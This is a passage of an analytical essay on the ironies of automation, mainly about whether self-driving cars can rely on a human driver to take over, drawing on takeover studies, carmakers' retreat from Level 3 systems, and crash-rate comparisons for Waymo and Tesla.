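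These three systems make a better case for active involvement than most of the laboratory studies do, because two of them have records from years of ordinary use. They also narrow the gap between the camps. Once activated, Autoland does not need a person to act in time, so it is full automation within stated conditions. One reason not to have such a system fly the whole trip is that routine flying would demand far higher reliability. The alternative to Autoland may be a crash, so it would be worth having even if it sometimes failed. Controllers also clear other traffic out of its way, which they could not do for every flight.

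Backup systems handle fewer situations than the people they protect. Ground-collision avoidance can't help a pilot with a failing engine choose where to land. The equivalent backup for the chemical plant is the automatic shutdown that Bainbridge recommended where stopping is simple and cheap.

### Work that is too slow, too fast or beside the point

In each of these designs, the person's work has to affect the result. Work that managers invent to keep people busy may not hold their attention. Bainbridge made this point about keeping a log, and the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* illustrates it.

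*On Your Watch*, a paper on automation in ship navigation, describes the voyage. The ship left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995, in good visibility and a calm sea, after the navigator had checked the equipment and found it in perfect condition. Soon afterwards the cable to the satellite-navigation antenna came loose, and the receiver switched to estimating the position from speed and heading. The autopilot kept following these estimates. The officers regularly marked the ship's position on the chart, but they took the position from the same receiver. About 34 hours after departure, the ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles off course.

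The officers did their regular task, but it could not reveal the error because they were comparing the receiver with itself. Plotting the position from a separate radio-navigation system would have exposed the error with no more effort. So the fault lay partly in the kind of work they had, which weakens any proposal that measures involvement by the amount of activity.

Some systems also change too quickly for people to control. Dawes (2020), in slides that pair each principle of human-centred automation with an objection, notes that people can only control things that vary less than about once a second. He adds that keeping a person as the final authority "is not always the safest way". The F-16's airframe, for example, is unstable by design, and computers make constant small corrections that no pilot could make quickly enough. The pilot stays actively involved by deciding where the aircraft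 should go, but practice at making those decisions would not help if all the computers failed.

Designers can often give a person the slower part of a task. The night operator could choose the production rate and the temperature while the controls handled the valves. The operator would keep an understanding of the process and some judgement about it, but not the feel for the valves needed to take over manually. The plant would therefore still need a second machine or a safe way to stop if the valve controls failed.

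### The automation conundrum

In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley defines the "automation conundrum" as the problem that, as designers add autonomy to a system and make it more reliable, its operators become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over when needed. Nightly failures keep an operator alert, but a machine that fails once in five years gives its operator little practice and good reason to attend to something else. Endsley's *Situation awareness and the future of automation* lists trust, changes in the information people receive and passive processing among the causes.

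People may not notice this happening. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) reports a Macquarie University study in which drivers using automation recognised hazards more slowly than people driving manually, yet overestimated their awareness and readiness to respond. Telling such drivers to take over whenever they feel unprepared would not help much, since they already feel prepared.

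The conundrum concerns what happens after a machine fails, but a more reliable machine also fails less often. Accidents can therefore become rarer even if people get worse at taking over. Lower awareness also does not translate directly into worse performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which pooled 87 studies, found only a moderate association between the two.

Active involvement addresses passive processing, one cause of the conundrum, better than it addresses trust. The air traffic study suggests that this is because people who make every decision themselves can still stop checking the information they use. The more reliable that information has been, the more reasonable it seems not to check. Backup systems largely avoid this problem as long as the person keeps doing the task, but a driver who starts to count on the automatic brakes has begun to treat the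 backup as the main system.

Keeping people involved also becomes harder to justify as the machine improves. An hour of manual work each shift does almost no harm when the automatic controls are only slightly better than the night operator, but it may spoil product or add risk when they are much better. The owner then has to defend that hour as practice for a failure that nobody at the plant has ever seen.

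## Why did some developers stop relying on a driver to take over?

In autumn 2012, Google lent self-driving Lexus cars to employees from outside the project for the freeway part of their commute. The volunteers drove to the freeway and merged by hand, then settled into a lane and switched the system on. Google told them the technology was at an early stage and they had to watch the road the whole time. They signed forms promising to do so and knew they would be on camera.

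Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, reported in *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) that the volunteers found their commutes less tiring. One woman said she now had the energy to exercise and cook dinner. But the volunteers broke their promise to watch the road. One man turned around at 65 mph to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone.

John Krafcik, who became chief executive in 2015, later disclosed videos from 2013 of employees putting on makeup, staring at their phones and sleeping at up to 56 mph, according to CleanTechnica's *Google/Waymo Stopped Testing Level 3 Self-Driving Tech After Testers Literally Fell Asleep*. Krafcik said the company gave up on systems that need a driver a couple of days after one of these naps. Matousek's *Google's self-driving car project stopped working on a system* reports that he blamed the technology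 for being so advanced that drivers "became too comfortable, too quickly".

Google decided to build cars that make the whole trip without human intervention. Another motive was to help people who cannot drive. That would have been a reason for full automation even if every volunteer had watched the road, since a car that needs a licensed driver is no use to someone who can't get a licence.

The trial is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Waymo offered only anecdotes and didn't report how many people volunteered, how many stopped watching, or how many failed to take over when they had to. Krafcik joined after the trial, and when he described it, the company had a driverless product to promote. People also cite the trial as a test of Level 3, which allows drivers to look away, but the car wasn't designed for that, and Google had told its volunteers to watch at all times, as at Level 2.

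### From inattentive drivers to a car without one

Google's reasoning needs four steps:

1. People stop watching a car that drives well, even if they have promised to watch and know that a camera is filming them.
2. People who have stopped watching cannot reliably take over in the time available.
3. No better way of warning drivers, monitoring them or limiting where the car operates would solve this well enough.
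4. The developer can build a car that needs no driver and is safe enough to use.

The trial supports step 1. Krafcik's comment that drivers had "lost contextual awareness" supports step 2, though he gave no figures. Google did not test step 3. Waymo says the team spent some time thinking about features to keep drivers engaged, and guesses that getting bored people to pay attention is "probably just as hard" as the difficult task of building a car that drives itself. Step 4 was unproven in 2013, and only the crash records of driverless cars could show whether it was right.

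Step 3 omits several alternatives. A car can track the driver's eyes, sound an alarm when the driver looks away, and slow to a stop if the driver does not respond. Google's cameras were a weak version of this. The company told volunteers it would take the system away if the footage showed them breaking the rules, but that threat did not stop the man who reached for his laptop.

A developer can also restrict the system to conditions where a late takeover does little harm. BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* (2023) announced a system that let drivers do other things at up to 60 km/h (37 mph), a speed from which a car can stop in a few car lengths.

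The person can also remain the driver, with the machine as the backup, as in automatic emergency braking. A team including de Winter of Delft University of Technology tried this with 91 people in a simulator, using an eye tracker to detect distraction and letting the computer take control only when needed. The team suggested not telling drivers when the backup was active, so that they would not come to rely on it.

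Google's choice did not immediately end passive monitoring. A developer needs years of road tests before it can remove the driver, and during those tests somebody has to sit behind the wheel and watch. Waymo's first commercial service, which opened in Arizona in 2018, still had backup drivers when Matousek wrote about it in 2019.

Professional test drivers also find this job hard. Carrier Management (2017) reported that Ford's engineers were dozing off while monitoring self-driving prototypes. The company tried bells, buzzers, warning lights, vibrating seats and shaking steering wheels, then put a second engineer in the car to watch the first. The engineers still struggled to follow what was happening. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, its safety driver was also "not in the loop", according to Automotive World's *The distinction between assisted and autonomous driving will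 be crucial*.

### How long does a takeover take?

Waymo's post cites one study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and another, from August 2015, in which some took up to 17 seconds. A car at 65 mph covers about 500 metres in 17 seconds. The second study came out two years after Google's decision, so Google cannot have based the decision on it.

Other estimates range even more widely. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites an experiment in which drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when there was no emergency. It also cites a meta-analysis of 129 studies, which found that the time depends on how much time drivers have, how urgent the situation is, what else they are doing and how the car alerts them. An average is therefore of little use to a designer. If most drivers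 respond in four seconds but a few need twenty, the car has to be safe for the slower drivers too.

A quick response to a takeover request can also be a poor one. In a study on a motorway near Gothenburg, the request itself could draw drivers' eyes away from the road, according to Chalmers, the Swedish university where the study's researcher, Linda Pipkorn, worked. Pipkorn recommended that the car remain responsible for safety until it hands over control, and preferably for some time afterwards.

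### Eyes on the hazard

Many drivers in takeover studies are looking away from the road when trouble starts. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested whether drivers who are looking at the road will act. The researchers, all at Volvo Cars, ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. The best-known result comes from two of those experiments, which involved 76 drivers.

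In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021), each participant sat in a Volvo that followed another car at up to 70 km/h and seemed to drive itself, although a safety driver in the back seat was standing in for the automation. The researchers told participants that the system could not handle some situations, such as objects in the lane. They reminded participants to look at the road if their eyes wandered, and required 30 of them to keep their hands on the wheel.

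After the participants' car had driven faultlessly for half an hour, the car in front swerved, revealing either a garbage bag or an inflatable car. The object had been briefly visible from the top of a rise, about 11 seconds before participants would reach it. When it reappeared, they had about three seconds left. Their car did not brake or warn them.

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers, or 28%, hit the object. All but one driver kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. None of those who crashed braked, only about half steered, and about a third never touched the wheel. Having to hold the wheel made no clear difference, since nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold it crashed, compared with 12 of the other 46.

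The drivers who crashed seem to have been waiting for the car to act. Afterwards, 95% of them said they had expected it to, despite what the researchers had told them. All 21 were among the 46 participants who reported high trust in the system, and none of the other 30 crashed. Participants rated their trust after the event, so the crash may have influenced their answers. They also knew they were in an experiment with an inflatable car and a researcher on board, and may have trusted Volvo to keep them safe. The 28% crash rate is a poor guide to how many drivers would crash on a real road, but the experiment shows that a person can see a hazard, know the rules and still not realise that they need to act.

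Victor and colleagues recommended that designers either stop relying on the driver or make it unmistakable that the system only assists an active driver, who leads and shares control. Both sides of the dispute over the ironies of automation could accept this recommendation and would reject what the study's participants had been asked to do.

### What an early warning changes

Drivers had much better conditions in a second experiment, a test-track study reported in *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020). They did not have to watch the road, but the car asked them to take over shortly before the hazard came into view. All of them took over and none crashed. They drove about as well as after a period of manual driving, whether the automation had been on for a short time or a longer one, up to about 15 minutes.

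People who were free to look away therefore did better than people who were supposed to be watching. The comparison is loose because the two experiments differed in other ways, but Pipkorn thinks the early warning probably explains the good result. This counts against the general form of step 2 of Google's reasoning, because people who have stopped watching can take over if the car warns them early enough.

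The car may not detect a problem early enough for the driver to take over. It can warn the driver minutes before a motorway ends, but it can't give that much warning of a mattress that has just fallen off a truck. Under the UN rule for Level 3 systems, which Pipkorn describes in draft form, the car waits at least ten seconds after requesting a takeover before it begins its own emergency manoeuvre, usually a stop. She points out that this assumes the car can detect a problem more than ten seconds ahead. According to S&P Global, a market-research firm, regulators have since extended the rule to speeds of 130 km/h. At that speed, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds.

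A car that can identify an obstacle 360 metres away usually doesn't need the driver to avoid hitting it. If it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, which is firm but well short of an emergency stop, it stops in about 165 metres. The driver would then be useful for getting around the obstacle. If the car detects the obstacle only 60 metres away, it cannot give the driver ten seconds to take over, so it has to brake or steer by itself. Asking the driver to take over therefore makes most sense for changes the car can predict, such as roadworks on the map or approaching rain, and for situations in which it has already stopped.

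This is a better argument against relying on a human fallback than the example of the sleeping employee, because it would apply even to an ideal driver who responded to every request within eight seconds. It doesn't rule out a Level 3 car that handles sudden dangers alone and requests the driver's help only with slow ones, though such a car would already be close to Level 4.

### Takeovers in everyday driving

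Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers from 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 systems on real roads, and analysed 6,206 in which the driver was simply keeping to a lane or following another car. In 65.6% of those that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the system switched off. These drivers had seen something they didn't like and stepped in without waiting for an alarm.

In 2,031 cases, the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead as the system switched off, and the danger usually increased in the next few seconds. Time to collision is how long the two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of these cases, it fell lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after the switch, because braking takes time to have an effect.

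The figure supports keeping automatic braking ready while the driver takes over. It does not show that people drove worse than the machine would have, because a gap that was already closing would probably have narrowed further whether the driver or the machine was in control. The study leaves out the most worrying cases, in which a driver should have taken over and never did.

The simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* found that people using a hands-off system responded to hazards later, and with less time to spare, than people driving themselves.

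### Can the car keep drivers attentive?

If monitoring drivers with a camera could keep them ready to act, step 3 would fail and Google could have sold its freeway system. Tests of such monitoring have had mixed results.

The first generation of driver monitors mostly measured the wrong thing. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two month-long studies that the institute ran on real roads with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In one, 14 people drove a Tesla whose system checked for attention by sensing force on the steering wheel. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, but the rate at which they escalated into stronger warnings fell by 64%. The drivers had learned when to nudge the wheel, and they looked away and took both hands off it more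 often around the alerts than they had at the start. In the other study, 29 people drove Volvos, and those with the newest software were doing something else, such as eating or using a phone, for more than 30% of the time the system was on.

The institute's researchers took some encouragement from the Tesla results because the reminders had clearly changed drivers' behaviour. If drivers learn exactly what the monitor requires, a monitor that requires them to look at the road should get them to do so.

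In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of monitor at the Technical University of Munich. Forty-five people each made five 25-minute drives in a simulated city. Cameras tracked their eyes, and the car warned them if they looked away for more than five seconds at a time, or for ten seconds in any thirty. Near the end of the fifth drive, the system silently failed to respond to a construction barricade across the lane.

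Among 22 people whose car had been completely reliable until then, 19 stepped in only after passing a speed-limit sign that should have alerted them. Eight let the time to collision fall below 1.5 seconds, and two hit the barricade. The monitor seems to have limited how long they looked away, since the share of time with eyes off the road stayed at about 20% across the drives. But like the Volvo reminders, it could not make them notice that the car was not responding to the barricade.

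The other 23 people had a less capable car, which prompted them to take over five times on every drive. They trusted it less, and the researchers concluded that these interruptions kept people monitoring and improved how they took over. The sample was mostly young men in a simulator, but the result agrees with Endsley's conundrum, in which greater reliability makes people less ready to take over. It also suggests that a carmaker could keep drivers alert by selling a car that regularly requires them to intervene, though this is an unattractive remedy.

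The evidence for step 3 is therefore stronger now than when Google relied on it, at least for Level 2 systems that almost never fail. Monitoring can stop drivers from sleeping or searching the back seat, the behaviours that alarmed Google, but it has not reliably got them to act when the car fails without warning.

### The carmakers disagree about Level 3

Volvo and Ford at first came to much the same conclusion as Google. The Drive's *Volvo R&D Chief on Tesla's Autopilot* reports that both companies planned to skip Level 3. Volvo's research chief, Mertens, said people could need 10 to 35 seconds to re-engage fully, and feared that a car would reach a corner it couldn't handle and need a daydreaming driver to take over. In a statement carried by Robotics Law Journal (2017), Volvo explained that a Level 4 car needs duplicate systems in case something breaks, because it does not require the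 driver to be the fallback.

Neither company kept to this position. By 2022 Volvo had promised an eyes-off system called Ride Pilot, reportedly Level 3 (The Drive, *Volvo's Next Electric SUV Will Have Hands-Free, Eyes-Off Self-Driving Tech*). Eckert and Roy reported for Reuters in February 2026 that Ford plans to sell an eyes-off system on affordable electric cars from 2028.

Mercedes-Benz and BMW went in the opposite direction. Both had put Level 3 on the road, and both withdrew it from their updated models in 2026. Dnistran reports in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* that the Mercedes system cost $2,500 a year in the United States and worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in daylight and good weather, at up to 40 mph. A Mercedes spokesman said the company did not want to offer something without much benefit to customers, and expected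 a better system within two or three years. BMW had charged €6,000 for its version. BMWBlog quoted its research chief, Joachim Post, as saying demand "was not at a stage where we could be profitable". Stellantis, which owns Jeep and Peugeot, had shelved its own programme in 2025 over cost, technical difficulty and doubts about demand.

The companies' stated reasons for these withdrawals were mostly commercial, though the withdrawals are sometimes taken as proof that handing control back to a driver doesn't work. Eckert and Roy cite a McKinsey survey that put the cost of developing a Level 3 highway system at up to $1.5 billion, about twice that of a Level 2 system that also works in cities. Liability is also a deterrent. S&P Global says the manufacturer is liable while a Level 3 system is driving, whereas at Level 2 the driver remains responsible. Eckert and Roy found the law less settled,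 but the analysts they cite agree that moving from Level 2 to Level 3 increases the manufacturer's exposure.

The takeover problem may still have contributed indirectly. A slow car in a traffic jam can wait safely for its driver to take over, but few people will pay €6,000 for a system that works only in traffic jams. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) argues that BMW's handover problem was "managed rather than solved". That seems true of narrower use in general, which can make a human fallback tolerable but makes the product less useful. But regulation and sensor limits also kept these systems slow, so nobody can say how much of the weak demand was due to the takeover problem.

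General Motors is trying to make the handover work at highway speed. *From 'hands-free' to 'eyes-off'* (St. John and Householder, 2026) describes a simulator near Detroit where volunteers play the phone game Candy Crush until the car signals them to take over. GM measures how many seconds they need to take full control. It also wants them not to intervene when the car is handling the situation, since an unnecessary takeover can cause trouble too. GM plans to launch the system on an electric Cadillac in 2028, and in October 2026 it said some petrol-powered pickups and large SUVs would follow. EconoTimes' *GM Plans Eyes-Off Driving* (2026) notes that GM has given no schedule for those.

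GM and Ford also have commercial reasons. An analyst told St. John and Householder that drivers are more willing to pay for a system that frees up some of their time, which happens only when they can stop watching the road. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told Reuters that Level 3 is a major technical challenge because the car must recognise that it needs help and then keep driving for at least six seconds, and probably much longer. He thinks it makes more regulatory sense to allow Level 4 in a range of conditions wide enough to be useful.

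In October 2026, St. John and Householder reported that no passenger car then in production had eyes-off technology. That is probably truer of the American market than of the world, since China had cleared a car with Level 3 capability the previous December. Most carmakers are working on more capable Level 2 systems instead. Levin's *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else* lists Ford, Mercedes, BMW, Rivian and others as preparing cars that drive from door to door while the owner watches. According to Lichtenberg's *The price is really the point* (2026), Ford will put the hardware for its next hands-free system on all its $28,350 Fathom pickups, and the company's self-driving chief speaks of leading customers "up the autonomy ladders".

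Manufacturers that retreated from Level 3 have therefore mostly gone back to having the driver passively monitor the car, a role that both camps think people do badly. Level 2 suits manufacturers because it costs less to develop and leaves the driver responsible. But an owner monitoring a car that drives from door to door will have even less to do than Google's volunteers, who had to merge onto the freeway themselves.

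## Do crash records show that removing the driver was right?

Google's decision assumed that a developer could build a car safe enough to use without a driver, which nobody could check in 2013. Waymo's cars have since covered enough miles without a driver to test that assumption. They crash much less often than people do on city streets, which supports the assumption for one company. It is harder to say whether removing the driver made the cars safer.

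### Counting comparable crashes

The best outside evidence comes from *Rise of the machines* (2026), by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). It compares the crashes of Level 4 cars from July 2021 to December 2024 with those of human drivers.

Driverless-car companies report a much larger share of their crashes than human drivers do, so comparing raw counts would make driverless cars look much worse than they are. Until mid-2025, a company had to tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, about almost any contact. One report described a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers fail to report more than half of their crashes to the police.

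The researchers started with 1,692 reports from several companies and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then dropped about a quarter because the car was not on a public road, a person was driving it, or no meaningful crash had occurred. They read the company's written account of each of the remaining 736 and asked whether "a reasonable person" would have reported the incident to the police, ignoring the company name on the car and any damage to costly sensors. They always counted an airbag deployment, but usually did not count a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion.

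They judged 80 crashes reportable and 79 possibly reportable, and counted both groups, which makes the driverless cars' record look worse. These judgements are subjective, but they are consistent with how often police were involved, which was in 68% of the reportable cases, 42% of the possible ones and 16% of the rest.

Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so the researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. Its cars had 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Waymo's rate would have matched the human rate at about 203 reportable crashes. For the true count to be that high, the researchers would have had to misjudge nearly half of the 308 driverless Waymo incidents they rejected, which seems very unlikely.

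The difference was largest for crashes that a driver usually causes. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 13 times, a rate 40% lower than for human drivers, but the margin of error just includes no difference. The three crashes with cyclists were too few to show whether Waymo does better or worse.

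### Four cities, one of them with two crashes

| City | Driverless Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |

Waymo had two crashes in Austin, slightly more than the 1.9 expected of human drivers over the same distance. One crash more or fewer would have changed this comparison greatly, so it provides almost no evidence about how well the cars drove there.

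Waymo had driven enough miles in San Francisco for a meaningful comparison, and its advantage there was only 35%. For crashes that caused injuries, the advantage was about 76%. The figure for human drivers covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars mostly stayed in the city. If the city's streets are harder to drive on than suburban streets, the comparison understates Waymo's advantage.

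Other differences favour Waymo. The researchers left freeways out of both sets of figures, but nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human ones. This suggests that Waymo's cars did more of their driving on slow streets, where crashes do less harm. Of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed, 31 were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. The human drivers also included people who were drunk, asleep or texting, so beating their average shows an improvement on how people actually drive, but an alert, sober driver would be harder to beat.

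### Waymo's own figures

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver, more than five times the distance in the IIHS study. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death (about three crashes instead of about 58).

The company counts outcomes that are hard to miss, such as injuries and airbag deployments, instead of judging written accounts. It raises the injury rate for human drivers to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. It also weights the human rates towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes.

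These adjustments are reasonable but make a large difference. The table compares Waymo's injury-crash rate with its own estimate of the human rate and with the unadjusted human rate from the IIHS study, all per million miles.

| City | Waymo's cars, to June 2026 | Human drivers, company estimate | Human drivers, IIHS figures for 2021–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.27 |
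| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 1.42 |

For San Francisco, two estimates of how often human drivers crash differ by a factor of five. Waymo's crash rate there is 90% lower than the human rate by the company's estimate and 47% lower by the other. The 47% figure is unfair to Waymo because it compares all Waymo crashes in which anyone alleged an injury with only the human crashes reported to police. Even by this comparison, Waymo's rate is about half the human rate or less in all four cities. There is little doubt that Waymo crashes less often than human drivers, though how much less is uncertain. Austin is no longer an exception now that Waymo has driven 21 million miles there.

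Empty cars don't explain the result either, because crashes with an airbag deployment also fell by 82%, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The age of the cars doesn't explain much of it. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

The figures cover only surface streets, although Waymo's cars now use some freeways. They don't adjust for the time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow. Waymo also says it hasn't driven far enough to judge deaths separately. At the rate in the IIHS data, about one fatal crash per 45 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have about six fatal crashes over the same distance.

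Both analyses depend on mileage that Waymo reports voluntarily. Anyone can check the crashes against federal records, but no federal rule requires companies to disclose their mileage.

### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

The obvious alternative to a driverless car is one that does most of the driving while its owner supervises. If this arrangement worked well, owners of such cars should have fewer crashes than owners of similar cars without the automation.

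IIHS (2024) described two studies of BMW and Nissan models that found little sign of this. In the first, a sister organisation compared insurance claims. Nissan Rogues with automatic emergency braking and a collision warning had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles. Adding Nissan's Level 2 system, which also steers, brought no further reduction. BMW's system brought none either.

The second study, by the institute's Jessica Cicchino, used police reports from 17 states and seemed to contradict this. Rogues with the Level 2 system had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no safety features, while those with only the warning and automatic braking had 49% fewer. But the extra benefit was just as large on slow roads, where people rarely use the system, as on fast ones. Headlights probably explain at least part of the apparent benefit, because Rogues with the system were more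 likely to have good ones and the differences were greatest after dark.

Neither study could establish whether the system was on at the time of a crash, and the cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so newer systems may do better. The results show that having drivers hand over the steering and watch added no measurable safety, but not that partial automation is dangerous. The institute's president, David Harkey, compared partial automation to power windows or heated seats. Automatic braking continues to do well in such studies. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* reports that automatic braking in reverse greatly reduced insurance claims because it prevents so many parking-lot collisions.

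This contrast fits the ironies of automation well. The design that keeps the person driving prevents crashes, and the design that needs no person apparently does too. The design in between, in which a person supervises the automation, has no clear benefit. But the Level 2 systems in these studies were ordinary products for highways, while Waymo's cars are expensive machines for city streets. The studies can't show how many crashes a Waymo car would have if it belonged to a private owner who had to watch it.

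### Tesla's route

Tesla sells the kind of system that Google decided not to sell. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system that drives on highways and city streets while the customer watches. In June 2025 Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin using a modified version of FSD, with an employee in the front seat as a safety monitor. It began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026 and, according to its *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026), launched rides without them in Dallas and Houston in April. Its newest robotaxi, the Cybercab, has no steering wheel or pedals.

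Tesla therefore reached driverless operation through a product that relies on passive monitoring. It is much harder to judge whether Tesla got there safely than whether Waymo did.

Carmakers must report certain crashes to NHTSA if a Level 2 system was on in the preceding 30 seconds. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted 236 such reports from Tesla for July 2026, up from 135 in March. Four of the July crashes were fatal, killing seven people. In one, a Tesla being used as a rideshare turned left across a motorcycle's path, and three people died. The software may have made the turn while the driver failed to stop it, or the driver may have taken over just before the turn. Tesla removed the written account and the software version from the public report. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, described further cases in November.

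These counts can't show that supervised driving is dangerous, because more customers driving more miles will have more crashes, and nobody outside the company has the mileage data needed to check its crash rates.

Tesla's own claims are not much more useful. Chief executive Elon Musk has displayed a chart claiming "85% less crashes" with FSD. A letter to the regulator from two senators, published by Senator Markey's office (2026) and drawing on a Reuters investigation, lists several problems:

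- Tesla counted crashes in which its own cars' airbags deployed, but compared them with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, which include many milder ones.
- It compared its fairly new cars with all American cars, which are older on average and have fewer safety features.
- It counted a crash against FSD only if the system was on within the last five seconds, so a driver who took over six seconds before impact got the blame.
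- Its count relies on data that the car transmits, and a severe crash can destroy the transmitter.

The five-second rule matters most for the ironies of automation. If the machine creates a danger and hands control to a driver who then fails to avoid the crash, the combined system has failed, but the rule can classify the crash as human error. Tesla's *Article 39*, a company document on FSD's safety, says that its fleet-wide comparisons don't control for weather, congestion, time of day or the difficulty of the driving. Customers may switch the system on mainly when driving is easy. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the safety researcher Koopman also criticised the company for publishing no injury figures, although it has to report injuries to the regulator.

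Tesla's driverless record is still short. The company reported 380,000 miles without a monitor by late July 2026, with no "notable" incidents (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). The total had passed one million by 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). In December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari could not establish whether that included miles with a monitor (*Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*).

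In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, from a newsletter critical of Tesla, Motorhead (2026) counted 24 driverless crashes in nearly two million miles through September. Nine of them happened between May and July, so Tesla's claim depended partly on what it counted as "notable". The total comes to about 12 crashes per million miles, more than three times the human rate in Austin.

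The newsletter's title overstates what this figure shows, because the 24 reports include bumps too minor to report to the police. If 22% were reportable, as Teoh and colleagues found for other companies, the rate would be about 2.6 per million, somewhat below the human rate. The true share is probably higher, because in 2025 the regulator stopped requiring reports of the most trivial incidents. Tesla's driverless cars could therefore be safer or less safe than human drivers. To find out, somebody would have to read and code the reports, as the institute did for the earlier ones.

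### Would a person in the seat have helped?

Waymo's record supports the last step of Google's reasoning, that a developer could build a car that is safe enough without a driver. It can't show that removing the driver prevented any crashes, because a Waymo car also differs from an ordinary car in its sensors, its maps, the streets it uses and the company that maintains it, and it can get advice from a remote worker. A fair test would run the same car and software on the same streets with and without a person watching.

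Besides the 64 driverless crashes, the IIHS researchers found 25 reportable crashes that happened while Waymo was testing with a person supervising in the car. They had no mileage for those tests, so they could not calculate a crash rate. The supervised cars would have the same rate as the driverless ones if they had driven about 19.5 million miles, and a higher rate if they had driven less.

California's records could supply part of the answer, because the state requires companies to report their test mileage. California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) gives 3,945,171 miles with a safety driver for all companies combined in the year to November 2024. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, cites state data showing 3,346,708 test miles for Waymo in 2025, after the IIHS study ends. If Waymo tested at a similar pace in earlier years, its California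 total for the three and a half years of the study would be a little under 12 million miles, plus an unknown distance in other states. The true total could therefore be above or below 19.5 million. The published figures are not enough to determine which, but a researcher could get further by matching each year's mileage to the California crash reports and coding them in the same way.

Older studies of the California data don't show whether removing the driver was right either. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) found 15 crashes per million test miles for Waymo from 2015 to 2019, counting even very minor ones. The driverless cars in the IIHS study had about seven per million before the researchers removed the trivial cases, but several more years of software development could explain the lower rate. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found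 that supervised test cars in San Francisco crashed about as often as Uber drivers, but it had too few driverless miles for a firm comparison.

Even with perfect mileage data, comparing crash rates with and without a driver could mislead, because companies use safety drivers when they expect trouble, such as when they try new software, new cities or higher speeds. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, a Turkish report on the federal filings, four of the first eight Cybercab crashes happened in driverless service, all at about 8 km/h or less. The two crashes with injuries happened with a driver in the car, but these were high-speed tests, so they are not evidence that the drivers caused the injuries.

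Federal reports on the whole industry have the same weakness. In *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, Espeland (2026) of NHTSA showed that cars with no safety driver accounted for 5% of automated cars' reported crashes in 2021 and 89% in early 2025, mostly because the cars now do much more driving alone. The reports also include 24 sideswipes in which a safety driver had deliberately switched the system off. The test car hit the other vehicle in eight of these, compared with eight of 242 sideswipes with no driver. The counts can't show whether people steer badly when they take over suddenly or take over only when a collision is already likely.

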